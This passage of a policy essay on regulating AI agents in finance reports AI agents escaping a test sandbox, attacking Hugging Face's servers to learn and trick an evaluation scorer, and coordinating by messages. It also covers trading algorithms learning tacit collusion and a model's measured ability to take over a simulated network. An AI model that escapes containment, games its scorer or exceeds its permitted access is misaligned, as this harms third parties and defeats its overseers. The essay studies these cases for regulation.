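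The agent ran on the Claude Sonnet 3.7 model. Its instructions were to make a profit, and it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. It chose the stock, set the prices, searched the web for suppliers and dealt with customers, who were Anthropic employees, over the company's chat system. People from Andon Labs restocked the fridge and, without telling the agent, acted as its wholesaler.

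The shop lost money. An employee asked for a cube of tungsten, a dense metal, and others made similar requests. The agent quoted prices without checking costs, and its steepest loss came from a large batch of metal cubes that it priced below what it had paid. When offered $100 for six cans of a soft drink that cost $15 online, it said only that it would keep the request in mind. It also gave discounts to almost anyone who pressed for them. One employee asked why it gave Anthropic staff a 25% discount when they made up 99% of its customers. The agent announced that it would end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

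The same agent turned down orders for sensitive items and refused to explain how to make harmful substances. It was fairly resistant to the kind of misuse that capability rules address, but it failed at the job it was given.

In December, Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reported on a second phase with newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5, and better tools, including a customer database and a display of each item's purchase cost. The business added machines in New York and London, and loss-making weeks largely disappeared. Anthropic counts the new procedures among the most effective changes, particularly a requirement to research prices and delivery times before quoting them. A second agent, added to manage the shopkeeper, helped less. Discounts fell by about 80% after it arrived, but it approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused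 them, and it tripled the number of refunds. Anthropic changed the models, tools and procedures in overlapping steps, so the results do not show how much each contributed.

The agents remained easy to fool. They were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for delivery in January until an employee told them that a 1958 US law forbids such contracts. They did worse in the newsroom of the *Wall Street Journal*, where Anthropic invited reporters to test the system. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026), a study of how the EU's AI law applies to agents, reports that the system lost over $1,000 there, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. According to the reporter's own account, carried by To Vima, the business was bankrupt after three weeks. The reporters were trying to exploit the agent, so this stress test is weak evidence of what it would lose with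 ordinary customers.

Neither kind of rule would have caught any of this. Claude Sonnet 3.7 may have crossed a compute threshold, but the resulting tests would have looked for skills such as hacking, and no developer has to show that its model can price goods. An office shop is also outside the regulatory perimeter, which seems right with so little at stake. The design of the experiment kept the losses small. The agent had little money to lose, and in the second phase it could not pay suppliers and had to go through a human for every purchase. These constraints worked like the limit that Knight lacked, on a much smaller scale.

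If a lender let a similar agent set interest rates, the lender's supervisor would be concerned with the losses, even though no dangerous capability was involved. Anthropic suspects that many of the mistakes came from training the models to be helpful, which made them too eager to please whoever was asking. If so, different training could reduce losses at many deployers at once, and developers' choices may affect market losses more than the separation of the two risks suggests. Anthropic both developed and operated the agent, so it could trace a commercial mistake back to the training, which an ordinary shop or bank could not do.

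### The intrusion into Hugging Face, July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the test measured how well several models could exploit software flaws. The agents were supposed to stay in an isolated environment, but they got out, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face to try to pass the test.

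Most of the activity came from one internal model. In a statement first published on 21 July and later updated, OpenAI (2026) called the model a research prototype the company had never intended to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, was also involved.

OpenAI let three outside researchers examine what the agents had done. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt worked at OpenAI's premises for a total of six days on behalf of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, which should have been working separately, exchanged messages between 7 and 13 July, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5% of the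 activity. In their written reasoning, the agents most often said they joined to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not contain the check they were worried about, so the intrusion did not improve their scores.

The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI's own monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, and the company connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day. OpenAI did not know that its own agents were responsible until four days after the attack became public, so a duty to report incidents would have been little use during that time.

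OpenAI could have noticed sooner, because one of its teams had seen agents passing messages and reaching the internet in late May. The people who handled a related security problem in early July did not learn how significant this was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed or failed to act on several such signs. After the incident, OpenAI cut off its researchers' access to the main model, delayed large training runs and isolated its tests more strictly. It now monitors the written reasoning of its more capable models whenever they use tools in training or evaluation. After one of the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

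Prudential rules did not apply to these events. Neither company is a bank or a broker, and no agent was trading, lending or making payments for a customer. OpenAI was arguably a deployer, since it was using the agents in its own research, but a financial supervisor would have had no market activity to oversee.

A capability rule that applies only from release would have missed the main model, but one that applies from training or from a developer's internal use would have covered it and could have required secure testing and round-the-clock monitoring. However, the harm came from a test for dangerous abilities, a kind of test that capability rules usually require. Lawmakers who require these tests also need to regulate the conditions in which developers run them.

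OpenAI's analysis suggests that the models' behavior depends heavily on the conditions in which they run. The company had left out safeguards that it applies to its public products to measure the models' full abilities. When it added the software and standing instructions from ChatGPT, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in some tests. It also estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. OpenAI produced both findings after the event, when it knew what to look for.

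The outside researchers could not check these claims. Their agreement with OpenAI excluded the effectiveness of its safeguards, and Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to examine only events from 7 to 13 July. This left out the warnings in May and the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own network. The researchers took no payment and were open about these limits. But a developer probably should not decide which weeks of an incident an investigator may study, and this seems to me a stronger argument for a public regulator than the intrusion itself.

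### Claude Mythos Preview, spring 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous for public release. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models, measured the model's hacking ability. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes The Last Ones, a practice network that simulates a company's systems. A full attack takes 32 steps, from first exploring the network to taking it over, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours.

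Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three of its ten attempts. It finished 22 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. It also succeeded 73% of the time on separate expert-level exercises, which no model could do before April 2025.

By a standard calculation, three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the same attack in six of ten attempts. That difference alone could be luck. But the newer version also completed a second network in three of ten attempts, and the earlier version had failed to complete that network, which makes a real improvement more likely. A regulator who tested the model only once would have had an outdated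 result within weeks.

The practice networks were easier targets than a well-run bank. They had no staff watching for intruders, AISI gave the model access to the network at the start, and nothing happened to the model if it set off an alert. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small and weakly defended networks, but AISI could not say whether it would succeed against strong defences. Tom Quinn, writing for the technology news site DIGIT, took this as a reason to doubt Anthropic's more alarming claims.

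The Hugging Face intrusion in July removed some of that doubt. OpenAI itself treated it as a sign that the abilities AISI measures carry over to real systems. The comparison is loose, since the intrusion involved different models and hundreds of agents working together. Hugging Face's defenders also caught the agents, which is some evidence that active defence works.

A model like Mythos Preview can put a bank at risk even if the bank has never bought an AI product, because attackers who have such a model leave the bank less time to fix its software. Suppose a bank takes 30 days to install a fix after a flaw becomes public, and attackers have usually needed 40 days to build a working attack. The bank installs the fix ten days before an attack is ready. If a new model cuts the attackers' time to two days, the bank is exposed for 28 days, during which a successful attack could stop its payments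 or cost it money. The FCA, the Bank of England and the Treasury have jointly warned that malicious use of frontier models threatens the safety and soundness of financial firms.

A capability rule could reduce this risk by limiting who can use the model, as Anthropic did voluntarily, but it would mostly delay the risk. By May, AISI had found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in three of ten attempts, as often as the first version of Mythos Preview. A prudential rule could require the bank to install fixes faster and to practise recovering from an attack. This would help whichever model the attackers used, but would not reduce the number of attackers with a capable model. Limits on the bank's own AI agents would be irrelevant, because the bank in the example has none.

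### Sorting the cases

The four cases fall into four different groups, depending on whether a well-designed rule of each kind would have addressed the harm.

| | A prudential rule would address it | A prudential rule would not address it |
|---|---|---|
| **A capability rule would address it** | Mythos Preview: the developer can restrict access, and banks can strengthen their defences | Hugging Face: the developer can contain and monitor its tests |
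| **A capability rule would not address it** | Knight Capital: the broker can block orders that breach its limits | Project Vend: the stakes were trivial and the shop was outside the regulatory perimeter |

Knight and Hugging Face are the clearest evidence that model risk and deployer risk can occur separately. Even perfect model testing would not have stopped Knight's router, and supervisors of banks and brokers would not have constrained OpenAI's tests, however well they did their job. Mythos Preview is different because a risk that began with a developer reached firms under financial supervision, so both kinds of rule would have had to address the same problem, one at the developer and the other at those firms. It is also the only one of the four cases without an actual loss, since AISI measured an ability in a simulation.

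These four incidents don't show how often the two risks occur separately. Someone looking for clean examples could find a few even if nineteen out of twenty serious incidents involved both a dangerous model and a careless deployer. None of the four involves a financial firm whose own agent did harm by using a dangerous ability, such as breaking into another company's system to complete a payment. If such incidents turn out to be common, the case for separate rules will be weaker.

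The selection also favors incidents that became public. Knight's loss was too large to hide, and Anthropic and OpenAI published the main accounts of their own agents' failures. If a bank loses a few million dollars to a faulty agent and absorbs the loss, the incident may never become public. Working out how often model risk and deployer risk coincide would require incident reports from both developers and financial firms that can be matched to each other.

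## Many deployers using the same model

Dividing the work between two regulators is hardest to defend when every deployer is well run but all depend on one model. A fault in that model is a *common exposure*, a shared source of loss that hits many firms at once.

### One hundred firms and one fault

Suppose 100 firms each use an AI agent, and each agent has a 1% chance per year of failing and costing its firm 1 unit of money. Together, the firms lose an average of 1 unit a year. If the failures are independent, the chance that ten or more agents fail in the same year is about one in 13 million.

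Now suppose that all 100 agents run on the same model and fail only when that model has a fault. The average loss is still 1 unit a year, but there is now a 99% chance of losing nothing and a 1% chance of losing 100 units.

A supervisor who examines any one firm finds a 1% chance of losing 1 unit in both cases, so a capital requirement based on that firm's own risk is also the same. Past losses may even be misleading. Over ten years, at least one of the firms with independent failures will almost certainly have lost money, while there is a 90% chance that none of the firms sharing a model will have. Someone who compared the two groups would probably conclude that the shared model was safer.

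Sharing a model also undermines insurance. If the firms kept a fund of 5 units to cover one another's losses and refilled it every year, independent failures would exhaust it about once in 1,900 years, but a fault in the shared model would exhaust it about once a century and leave 95 units of losses unpaid.

Enough capital to cover each firm's own loss may not be enough when many firms lose money at once, because losses that arrive together tend to grow. Suppose 100 firms each have 1.2 units of capital, and a model failure can make each lose 1 unit. A firm that takes this loss alone sells some assets at the normal price and survives. If all 100 firms sell similar assets in the same week, and lower prices make each lose another 0.3 units, they all become insolvent.

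### Why adding firms does not help

Nagaraj and Lee (2026) give this problem a general mathematical form in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*. Both work in the US Federal Reserve System, but their monograph is preliminary and presents only their own views.

They begin with a formula that banks use for loans, in which the expected loss is the probability of default, times the share of the loan lost in a default, times the amount outstanding. Their version for an agent is

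expected harm = probability of a harmful action × severity × reach

The probability of harm depends on how long the agent works without review. If each step has a chance h of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful action in T steps is 1 − (1 − h)^T. With h at 0.1%, that is about 1% for 10 steps and 9.5% for 100. Severity depends on how much of the damage the firm can undo. A bank that detects 80% of bad payments in time and can reverse half of those recovers 40% of the money and loses 60%. Reach is how much the agent's actions can affect, such as the number of accounts or the amount of money. At this bank, an agent that takes 100 steps and can affect €1 million has an expected harm of about €57,000 (9.5% × 60% × €1 million).

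Multiplying the three averages can understate the harm, because an attacker may raise all three factors at once by triggering bad actions, silencing alarms and gaining access to more accounts. In an illustrative simulation by Nagaraj and Lee, the expected harm was 2.1 times the product of the averages.

The measure used for a whole population of agents is *expected shortfall*, the average loss in the worst cases (here, the worst 5%). In the main illustration, a shared model has a 3% chance of a fault that makes each agent lose 1 unit. Each agent also loses an average of 0.15 units for unrelated reasons, so the average total loss per agent is 0.18 units.

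As the number of agents grows, the unrelated losses average out to 0.15 units per agent, but losses from the shared fault do not average out. The shared fault accounts for three of the worst five cases in every hundred, so the average loss across those five approaches 0.6 + 0.15 = 0.75 units per agent. Adding more agents cannot reduce tail losses below this level. A simulation with 2,048 agents gave 0.752.

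The same calculation gives an expected shortfall of 0.2 units per firm if the 100 firms share a model, and this figure doesn't change with the number of firms. If failures are independent, the expected shortfall per firm is about 0.034 units for 100 firms and 0.012 for 10,000, which is close to the long-run average of 0.01.

Bankers already know this pattern from recessions, which cause many borrowers to default together no matter how many loans a bank has made. The Basel formula for credit risk accounts for a common economic factor, but not for many lenders using the same model to choose their borrowers.

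### What separating the firms changes

Engineers often limit damage by dividing a system into isolated segments, which works well against failures that spread from one agent to another, for instance through shared passwords or tools. If each compromised agent passes the problem to fewer than one other agent on average, the outbreak dies out. If it passes the problem to two others on average, an outbreak that takes hold reaches about 80% of the population. In a simulation of 4,000 agents, Nagaraj and Lee found that four isolated segments cut this to 20%, and sixteen cut it to 5%. These limits assume that the outbreak starts in a single segment, and an attacker who can break into all sixteen at once can still reach 80% of the agents.

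Isolating networks and passwords does not contain a fault inside the model, because every segment has a copy of it. Nagaraj and Lee conclude that the floor on irreversible harm can be lowered only by taking the dangerous permission away from the agents or by reducing the share of agents exposed to the common fault. In their example, the floor is 0.304 units per agent when every agent is exposed and 0.157 when half are. Reviewing the agents' actions does not lower the floor, because Nagaraj and Lee assume that review always comes too late to stop an irreversible action. That assumption would not apply to a bank that holds large payments for an hour before sending them.

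The benefit of reducing the exposed share also depends on the assumption that the agents removed from the exposed group have no common fault of their own. Real firms would switch to another model with its own faults. If 50 of the 100 firms used a second model, and each model had an independent 1% chance of a fault, the chance of losing all 100 units would fall from 1% to 0.01%. But the chance of losing at least 50 would almost double, to 1.99%, and the expected shortfall would not change.

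Whether a second model helps therefore depends on how large a loss the financial system can bear. If it can bear 60 units, two models are much safer than one. If it can bear only 40, two models are worse than one, because a fault in either is enough to cause a crisis. Three models would solve that problem, because one fault would cause a loss of at most 34 units and the chance of two faults in the same year is about 0.03%.

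Using different models may not prevent agents from suffering losses together if the agents respond to one another. Nagaraj and Lee consider agents that partly copy the average behaviour of the rest. If they copy more in a crisis than in calm conditions, their losses rise together even though no two agents share a model. In their illustration, the average loss per agent rises from about 0.17 units in calm conditions to 0.375 under stress. Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge that no experiment has yet tested whether agents copy more under stress.

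### Experiments with trading agents

*AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (Aldridge and Krawciw, 2026) reports a simulation of two trading agents. Each agent's return depends partly on a signal that both use, such as a public news feed, and partly on its own luck. Joint drawdown risk, the chance that both lose money in the same period, rises from 39.2% in calm markets to 79.3% under stress.

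The two percentages were inputs to the simulation. Aldridge and Krawciw fixed them in advance, solved for the settings that would produce them, and then ran a million random draws to confirm the arithmetic. They also assumed that each agent's chance of losing money rises from 60% to 85% under stress. At those rates, two independent agents would lose together 36% of the time in calm markets and 72% under stress. The shared signal adds only about three percentage points in calm markets and seven under stress. The rest of the increase comes from assuming that each agent does worse in a crisis. Aldridge and Krawciw describe the simulation as illustrative, and it provides no evidence of how strongly real agents move together.

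Agents can also learn to coordinate. Aldridge and Krawciw report that Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) simulated well-informed traders that used reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error from its own profits. The algorithms ended up earning more than they would have by competing, although nobody had instructed them to collude and they could not communicate. They underused their information, which made prices less informative and the market less liquid, meaning harder to trade in without moving the price.

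Dou, Goldstein and Ji found two ways this result can arise. One is a price-trigger strategy, in which traders hold back but compete hard again if the price suggests that someone has stopped holding back. An invented example shows why this can be profitable. Two traders know that a share priced at 100 is worth 112, and every ten shares they buy raise the price by 1.

- If they compete, each buys 40 shares, the price goes to 108 and each earns 160.
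- If both hold back and buy 30, the price stops at 106 and each earns 180.
- If one of them cheats and buys 45 while the other buys 30, the price reaches 107.5 and the cheat earns 202.5.

Cheating gains 22.5 once, but a return to competition costs the cheater 20 in every later round, so two such rounds are enough to make cheating unprofitable. An algorithm can learn this from its profits and the price alone. Other investors see a price of 106, whereas competition would have brought it closer to the true value.

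The other route is a flaw in how the algorithms learn. An algorithm that loses money on an aggressive trade through bad luck may permanently stop making that kind of trade, and if all the algorithms do this, competition weakens without any punishment. Neither route requires the traders to use the same model, so requiring firms to use different models would not necessarily prevent collusion.

Other evidence suggests that AI traders might calm markets. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2025) repeated Cipriani and Guarino's 2009 experiment on herding, which means following other investors against one's own information. The original experiment used 32 professionals from financial institutions in London. Hansen and Lee replaced them with four language models: two versions of Claude, one of Meta's Llama models and Amazon's Nova Pro. Lee also co-wrote the monograph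 on shared models.

In the experiment, an asset is worth either 0 or 100, with equal probability. Eight traders act one at a time. Each sees the earlier trades, the current price and a private signal that is right 70% of the time. When the price is 50, a good signal raises the asset's expected value to 70, so the trader should buy. In one version, the price adjusts fully after every trade, and traders always do best by following their own signals. In another, it adjusts too slowly, so following the crowd is sometimes more profitable.

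Across these versions, the language models followed their own signals in 61% to 97% of decisions, compared with 46% to 51% for the professionals. The models traded the same way regardless of their signals in at most 9% of decisions, compared with about 20% for the professionals. When the models did this, they usually traded against the crowd. Hansen and Lee infer that AI advice could reduce the number of price bubbles caused by herding.

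Small changes to the instructions weakened this result. After the researchers told the models when following the crowd would be profitable, the models began to do it, though they still passed up most of the opportunities. The researchers also changed the colours of the signals, so that red meant good news and green meant bad. About a quarter of all decisions were then plain errors, such as buying on bad news, even though the instructions stated the probabilities as clearly as before. A firm would probably not choose such labels, but the models evidently relied on associations from their training when the task needed only arithmetic.

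These results are compatible with the concern about shared models, because the experiment gives each trader a separate signal. If eight traders each follow an independent signal that is right 70% of the time, all eight will be wrong together about once in 15,000 cases. If eight firms use one model to read the same news, they may in effect share a single signal, in which case all eight will be wrong together 30% of the time. They would not be herding by Hansen and Lee's definition, since each would be following its own information. Hansen and Lee call this risk model monoculture and leave it outside their study.

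### From simulations to live markets

Other simulations are less reassuring. *Machine Spirits* (2026), a study of language-model agents in asset markets, concludes that these markets can behave in many different ways and that bubbles are hard to predict. It also warns that agents seeking to maximise their earnings may make prices more volatile. *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (2026) warns that its results describe simulated agents under controlled conditions and do not forecast real crises.

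That warning applies to all these experiments. The researchers decide how many agents there are, what they can see and how prices respond. A real trading firm may limit its agents' orders or require a person to approve them, and other investors may buy when prices fall. Hansen and Lee's four models also all date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently.

Gong (2026), in *AI Agents in Financial Markets*, argues that the effect on the financial system depends less on how intelligent the models are than on how firms distribute, connect and govern their agents. If so, an experiment could exaggerate the danger by leaving out the firms' own controls, or understate it by leaving out their shared suppliers. Gong expects firms to keep agents under human supervision in the near term, and calls his test on public market data exploratory.

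Live data have a different weakness because several causes can produce the same pattern. If many agents sell at once, they may share a faulty model, they may have read the same accurate news, or they may be reacting to each other's sales. Nagaraj and Lee point out that market-wide totals cannot separate these explanations. To do so, a supervisor would need deliberate variation, such as having some firms change models while the rest do not.

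The best-known episodes in real markets involved earlier kinds of automation. In August 2007, as Aldridge and Krawciw recount, one or more large quantitative funds sold holdings quickly, and the falling prices caused losses at many other funds that held similar portfolios. The funds had no formal connection. In the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, automated strategies reacted to one another and US markets plunged within minutes. Both episodes show that price movements alone can harm separate firms at the same time, but neither involved a shared AI model.

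Strategies that use language models also show some evidence of crowding. Aldridge and Krawciw describe research by Didisheim and colleagues, who tested a strategy of trading on a language model's reading of the news. Its five-year Sharpe ratio, a measure of return for the risk taken, fell from a peak near 4.5 to between 2.1 and 2.5 after 2018, when such models became widely available. Didisheim and colleagues attribute the fall to more investors using the same kind of information. This is a plausible sign that firms are making similar trades, but a shrinking profit is much less severe than a joint collapse.

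In July 2026, the hedge fund Situational Awareness, which had borrowed heavily to bet on AI companies, had to sell all its publicly traded shares at a discount. People chose the fund's positions, so this is an example of concentration and debt rather than of AI agents failing together.

The intrusion into Hugging Face is a closer example from outside finance, since most of the agents' activity came from one model. But the agents also exchanged messages, so the episode does not show how much of their common behaviour came from the shared model.

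### What each kind of rule misses

Rules for individual firms can still limit the damage from a common fault. If a supervisor halves the amount that each of the 100 agents can lose, the worst total loss falls from 100 units to 50, even if the supervisor does not know that the firms share a model. But the supervisor cannot tell how strict the limit needs to be. A limit that is sensible when three firms use a model may be far too loose when 100 do, and the supervisor cannot learn from any one firm's accounts how many others use the same model.

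Testing before release is limited in a different way, because a developer with no customers yet cannot know how widely its model will be used. Suppose it finds that the model misjudges one kind of business loan in 1% of economic conditions. That error might cost almost nothing if a single small lender uses the model, but a great deal if the model guides half the country's lending. A capability rule might not even require the developer to test for this kind of error.

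Customers' instructions also matter. Hansen and Lee's models followed the crowd more if the researchers told them when doing so would be profitable, and Nagaraj and Lee conclude that the operator largely determines how strongly agents respond to one another. If most trading firms gave their agents similar profit targets, the agents could behave alike in a way that no test of the model without those instructions would reveal.

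To estimate the size of a common exposure, an authority needs to know which firms use which version of a model, what they use it for and how much money depends on it. The developer or its resellers know much about which firms use which version, and financial supervisors can find out the rest. If the regulators of developers and deployers do not share their records, both could miss the common exposure even if each does its own job well.

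### Possible remedies

**Disclosing dependencies.** Aldridge and Krawciw propose that financial firms report the outside models and data feeds on which their agents depend. For fraud-detection systems, they would also have firms estimate how much of each decision comes from shared data rather than the firm's own. Besides the risk of losses, a bad update to one supplier's fraud score could make the many banks that use it all refuse payments from the same honest customers on the same day.

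A useful report would have to identify the underlying model, because ten banks may buy from ten software companies that all rent the same one. It would also have to give the model's version, since an update may reach some firms before others. The supervisor could then calculate how concentrated the market is. Nagaraj and Lee suggest a Herfindahl index, which adds up the squares of the market shares. A market split evenly between two models scores 0.50, and a market where one model has 70% and three others have 10% each scores 0.52. Despite the similar scores, a fault in the most widely used model would hit half the firms in the first market and 70% in the second, so the supervisor should look at the largest share too. Disclosure does not reduce the risk by itself, but the supervisor would need it to apply the other remedies without guessing.

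Nagaraj and Lee's main policy conclusion is that authorities should limit shared dependence on any one model before something goes wrong. Banking has a partial precedent in the limit on how much a bank may lend to one borrower, but that limit protects each bank separately. If a regulator told every firm to divide its work between two models, all 100 firms could choose the same two. A fault in either would still cause a total loss of 50 units, but each firm would lose only half a unit, which more of them could survive.

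Splitting work between two models can increase losses if the second is less reliable. If the first has a 1% chance of a fault and the second has a 3% chance, for example, an equal split raises the average yearly loss from 1 unit to 2. The two models may also share faults because their developers used similar training data, in which case using both adds little diversity. A cap on a model's share of the whole market would require someone to decide which firms must stop using it, and no bank can tell from its own records when the market is near the cap. The EU and the UK already have some form of direct oversight of critical suppliers, which avoids having to choose between firms by trying to make the shared supplier more reliable.

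Developers could send each new version to a few customers first. Software companies do this routinely, and Nagaraj and Lee note that it reduces the share of agents exposed to a bad update. If a fault appears while only five of the 100 firms have the new version, the loss is 5 units instead of 100. This is probably the cheapest remedy for faults that show up quickly. Staging would not catch a model that approves bad loans, since borrowers may take two years to default. A rule requiring staged updates would also have to apply to developers, and a financial supervisor may have no power to instruct them.

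**Halting the market.** Stock exchanges already have circuit breakers, which stop trading when prices fall too far. For most of the trading day in the United States, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 halts trading in all shares for 15 minutes. Hansen and Lee expect circuit breakers to help when investors are following the crowd by mistake, but to help less when investors have a good reason to sell, such as a bank being short of capital.

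A halt gives people time to find the fault, but if they don't find it, the agents will resume trading with the same faulty model. A halt also covers only activity on an exchange. Agents elsewhere would go on approving loans and sending payments, some of which nobody could reverse. A market-wide kill switch for AI agents, an idea under discussion in Britain, would reach further by stopping the agents themselves. But switching off the agents of 100 firms at once is also a common shock, and customers may depend on those agents for payments or credit. Firms would need another way to provide those services, and they would have to practise using it beforehand.

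## The European Union: one AI law, several supervisors

The European Union comes closer than Britain or the United States to covering both risks with one law. Its AI Act, in force since August 2024, places duties on developers of large models, companies that build AI systems and businesses that use them. But several authorities share enforcement, and the Act leaves older laws to deal with most threats to a financial firm's solvency.

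### Models, systems and deployers

Articles 51 to 55 of the Act regulate the largest models by capability. They apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the European Commission describes as the most advanced models at a given time and any others with an equivalent impact. The Act presumes that any model above the 10^25 FLOP threshold has systemic risk. A developer can argue that its model lacks the relevant capabilities despite exceeding the threshold, and the Commission can add a model that falls below it. The EU can therefore correct some of the errors of a fixed threshold, if the Commission has enough staff to spot the exceptions.

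The developer must test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave. It must also reduce any systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack. A voluntary code of practice sets out the details. Developers that sign its safety chapter must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. They must also look for other systemic risks, but the list of four does not include ordinary bad trades or bad loans.

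The AI Office, a department of the Commission, enforces these duties. They took effect in August 2025, but the enforcement powers began only on 2 August 2026. The Office can now demand documents and test a model itself. The Commission can order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, and can fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer does not need the Office's approval before releasing a model.

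The definition of a general-purpose model in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 51* also excludes models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before it puts them on the market. The main model in the Hugging Face intrusion was such a prototype, so the AI Office probably could not have told OpenAI how to contain it.

The Act regulates AI systems, as distinct from models, mostly by their purpose. A system is "high-risk" if it is a safety component of certain regulated products covered by Annex I or has a sensitive use listed in Annex III, such as choosing job applicants. The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, check the quality of its data, keep records, make human oversight possible and ensure suitable accuracy. Article 26 requires the deployer to follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to competent staff, monitor the system, keep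 its logs for at least six months and report serious incidents.

The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but in July the European Union adopted the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments that moved the start to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for Annex I products. Lawmakers said technical standards and national authorities were not ready. For 16 months from August 2026, the EU can enforce its rules on the most powerful models but not its main rules on sensitive uses of AI.

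The delay also exempts more systems. If a system is already on the market or in use when the duties start, the duties apply to it only if its design later changes significantly. A bank that installs a credit scorer in November 2027 and doesn't change its design could use it for years without meeting the new duties.

### A bank's credit-scoring system

Hogan Lovells' *AI regulation in financial services* explains that Annex III of the AI Act covers systems that evaluate the creditworthiness of individuals, with an exception for detecting financial fraud. It therefore doesn't cover a system that scores only companies. According to William Fry's *High risk AI in financial services*, the Commission's draft guidelines treat a credit scorer as high-risk whatever other functions it has, so a bank can't avoid the rules by putting the scorer inside a general customer-service agent.

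Leaving the final decision to a loan officer would probably not keep the system out of the high-risk category either. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) treat a tool that ranks job candidates as high-risk even if recruiters can override it, because it is enough that the ranking appreciably influences their decision. The Act has an exemption for minor tasks, but it never applies to a system that profiles people, as a credit scorer does.

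A bank that builds its own credit-scoring system is both its provider and its deployer under the AI Act. As provider, the bank judges for itself whether the system meets the requirements, because the Act does not require an outside inspection of credit systems before use. Before using the system as deployer, it must assess how the system might affect applicants' fundamental rights, and it must tell them that it uses the system. A bank that follows the governance rules in financial law automatically satisfies the Act's duty to monitor the system.

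These duties mainly protect applicants. The scorer must be suitably accurate, but the Act does not limit how much the bank may lose if the scorer approves too many bad loans. Capital requirements and exposure limits still have to limit those losses. In Tinbergen's terms, the EU has added an instrument for another target, the fair treatment of individuals, without replacing its prudential rules.

Enforcement against the bank depends on Article 74(6). Each EU country has *market surveillance authorities*, which check products that are on sale or in use. For a high-risk system that a regulated financial firm supplies or uses, the authority is normally the firm's national financial supervisor, if the system's use is directly connected with the firm's financial services. The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 74*, also lets a country choose another body if it ensures coordination.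 Under this test, the bank's financial supervisor would check its credit scorer, but a different authority would check the software its personnel department uses to rank job applicants.

Article 74 gives the supervisor full access to the provider's documentation and training data. The supervisor can also see the source code if it needs the code to judge compliance and other checks have proved insufficient. These powers apply to the provider, so a financial supervisor should be able to examine a software company that sells credit scorers to banks, even though financial regulation doesn't cover the company. A recital (an explanatory passage) reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu allows supervisors to build this work into their existing procedures. That would spare banks some duplicate inspections and let people who understand lending judge the systems, although Reed and colleagues' doubts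 about regulators' technical expertise also apply here.

### A trading agent

Suppose the same bank lets an agent trade shares. Annex III does not list trading, and the agent is not a safety component of a regulated product such as a lift or a medical device, so it isn't high-risk. Articles 26 and 74(6) therefore don't apply to it. The bank still has a general duty to support its staff's understanding of AI, and the developer of the underlying model has its own duties, but the Act adds little else.

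The main rules for the agent come from MiFID II, the EU's 2014 directive on securities markets. The directive defines algorithmic trading as trading in which a computer algorithm automatically decides things such as whether to place an order, or its timing, price or quantity, with limited or no human intervention. The definition does not depend on how the algorithm works, so it covers a language-model agent as well as a fixed formula. It would probably not cover an agent that only suggests trades to a person who then decides on and places each order.

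Article 17 of MiFID II requires firms to have resilient systems, trading limits and controls that stop erroneous orders. More detailed rules require:

- checks on the price, value and volume of orders before they leave the firm;
- a limit on how many times a strategy can repeat, after which the system stops until a member of staff restarts it;
- a kill function that can immediately cancel all the firm's unexecuted orders;
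- real-time monitoring, with alerts within five seconds of a problem;
- testing before first use and before any substantial update.

A working limit on repetition would have stopped Knight Capital's router early.

Changes by suppliers are harder to deal with. The firm remains responsible for trading software it buys, but it cannot test an update it doesn't know about.

Most other commercial agents also fall outside the high-risk rules. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a guide for companies that supply agents, discusses an agent that checks invoices and triggers payments. It becomes high-risk if it evaluates people's creditworthiness, but not because it can move money. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, a system that compares tender offers, such as a manufacturer's purchasing agent, is not high-risk merely because some bidders are self-employed,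 unless it is in effect judging the person instead of the offer. Among agents that trade, pay, lend or contract, the high-risk rules therefore mainly cover those that lend to individuals.

### When one company supplies both the model and the system

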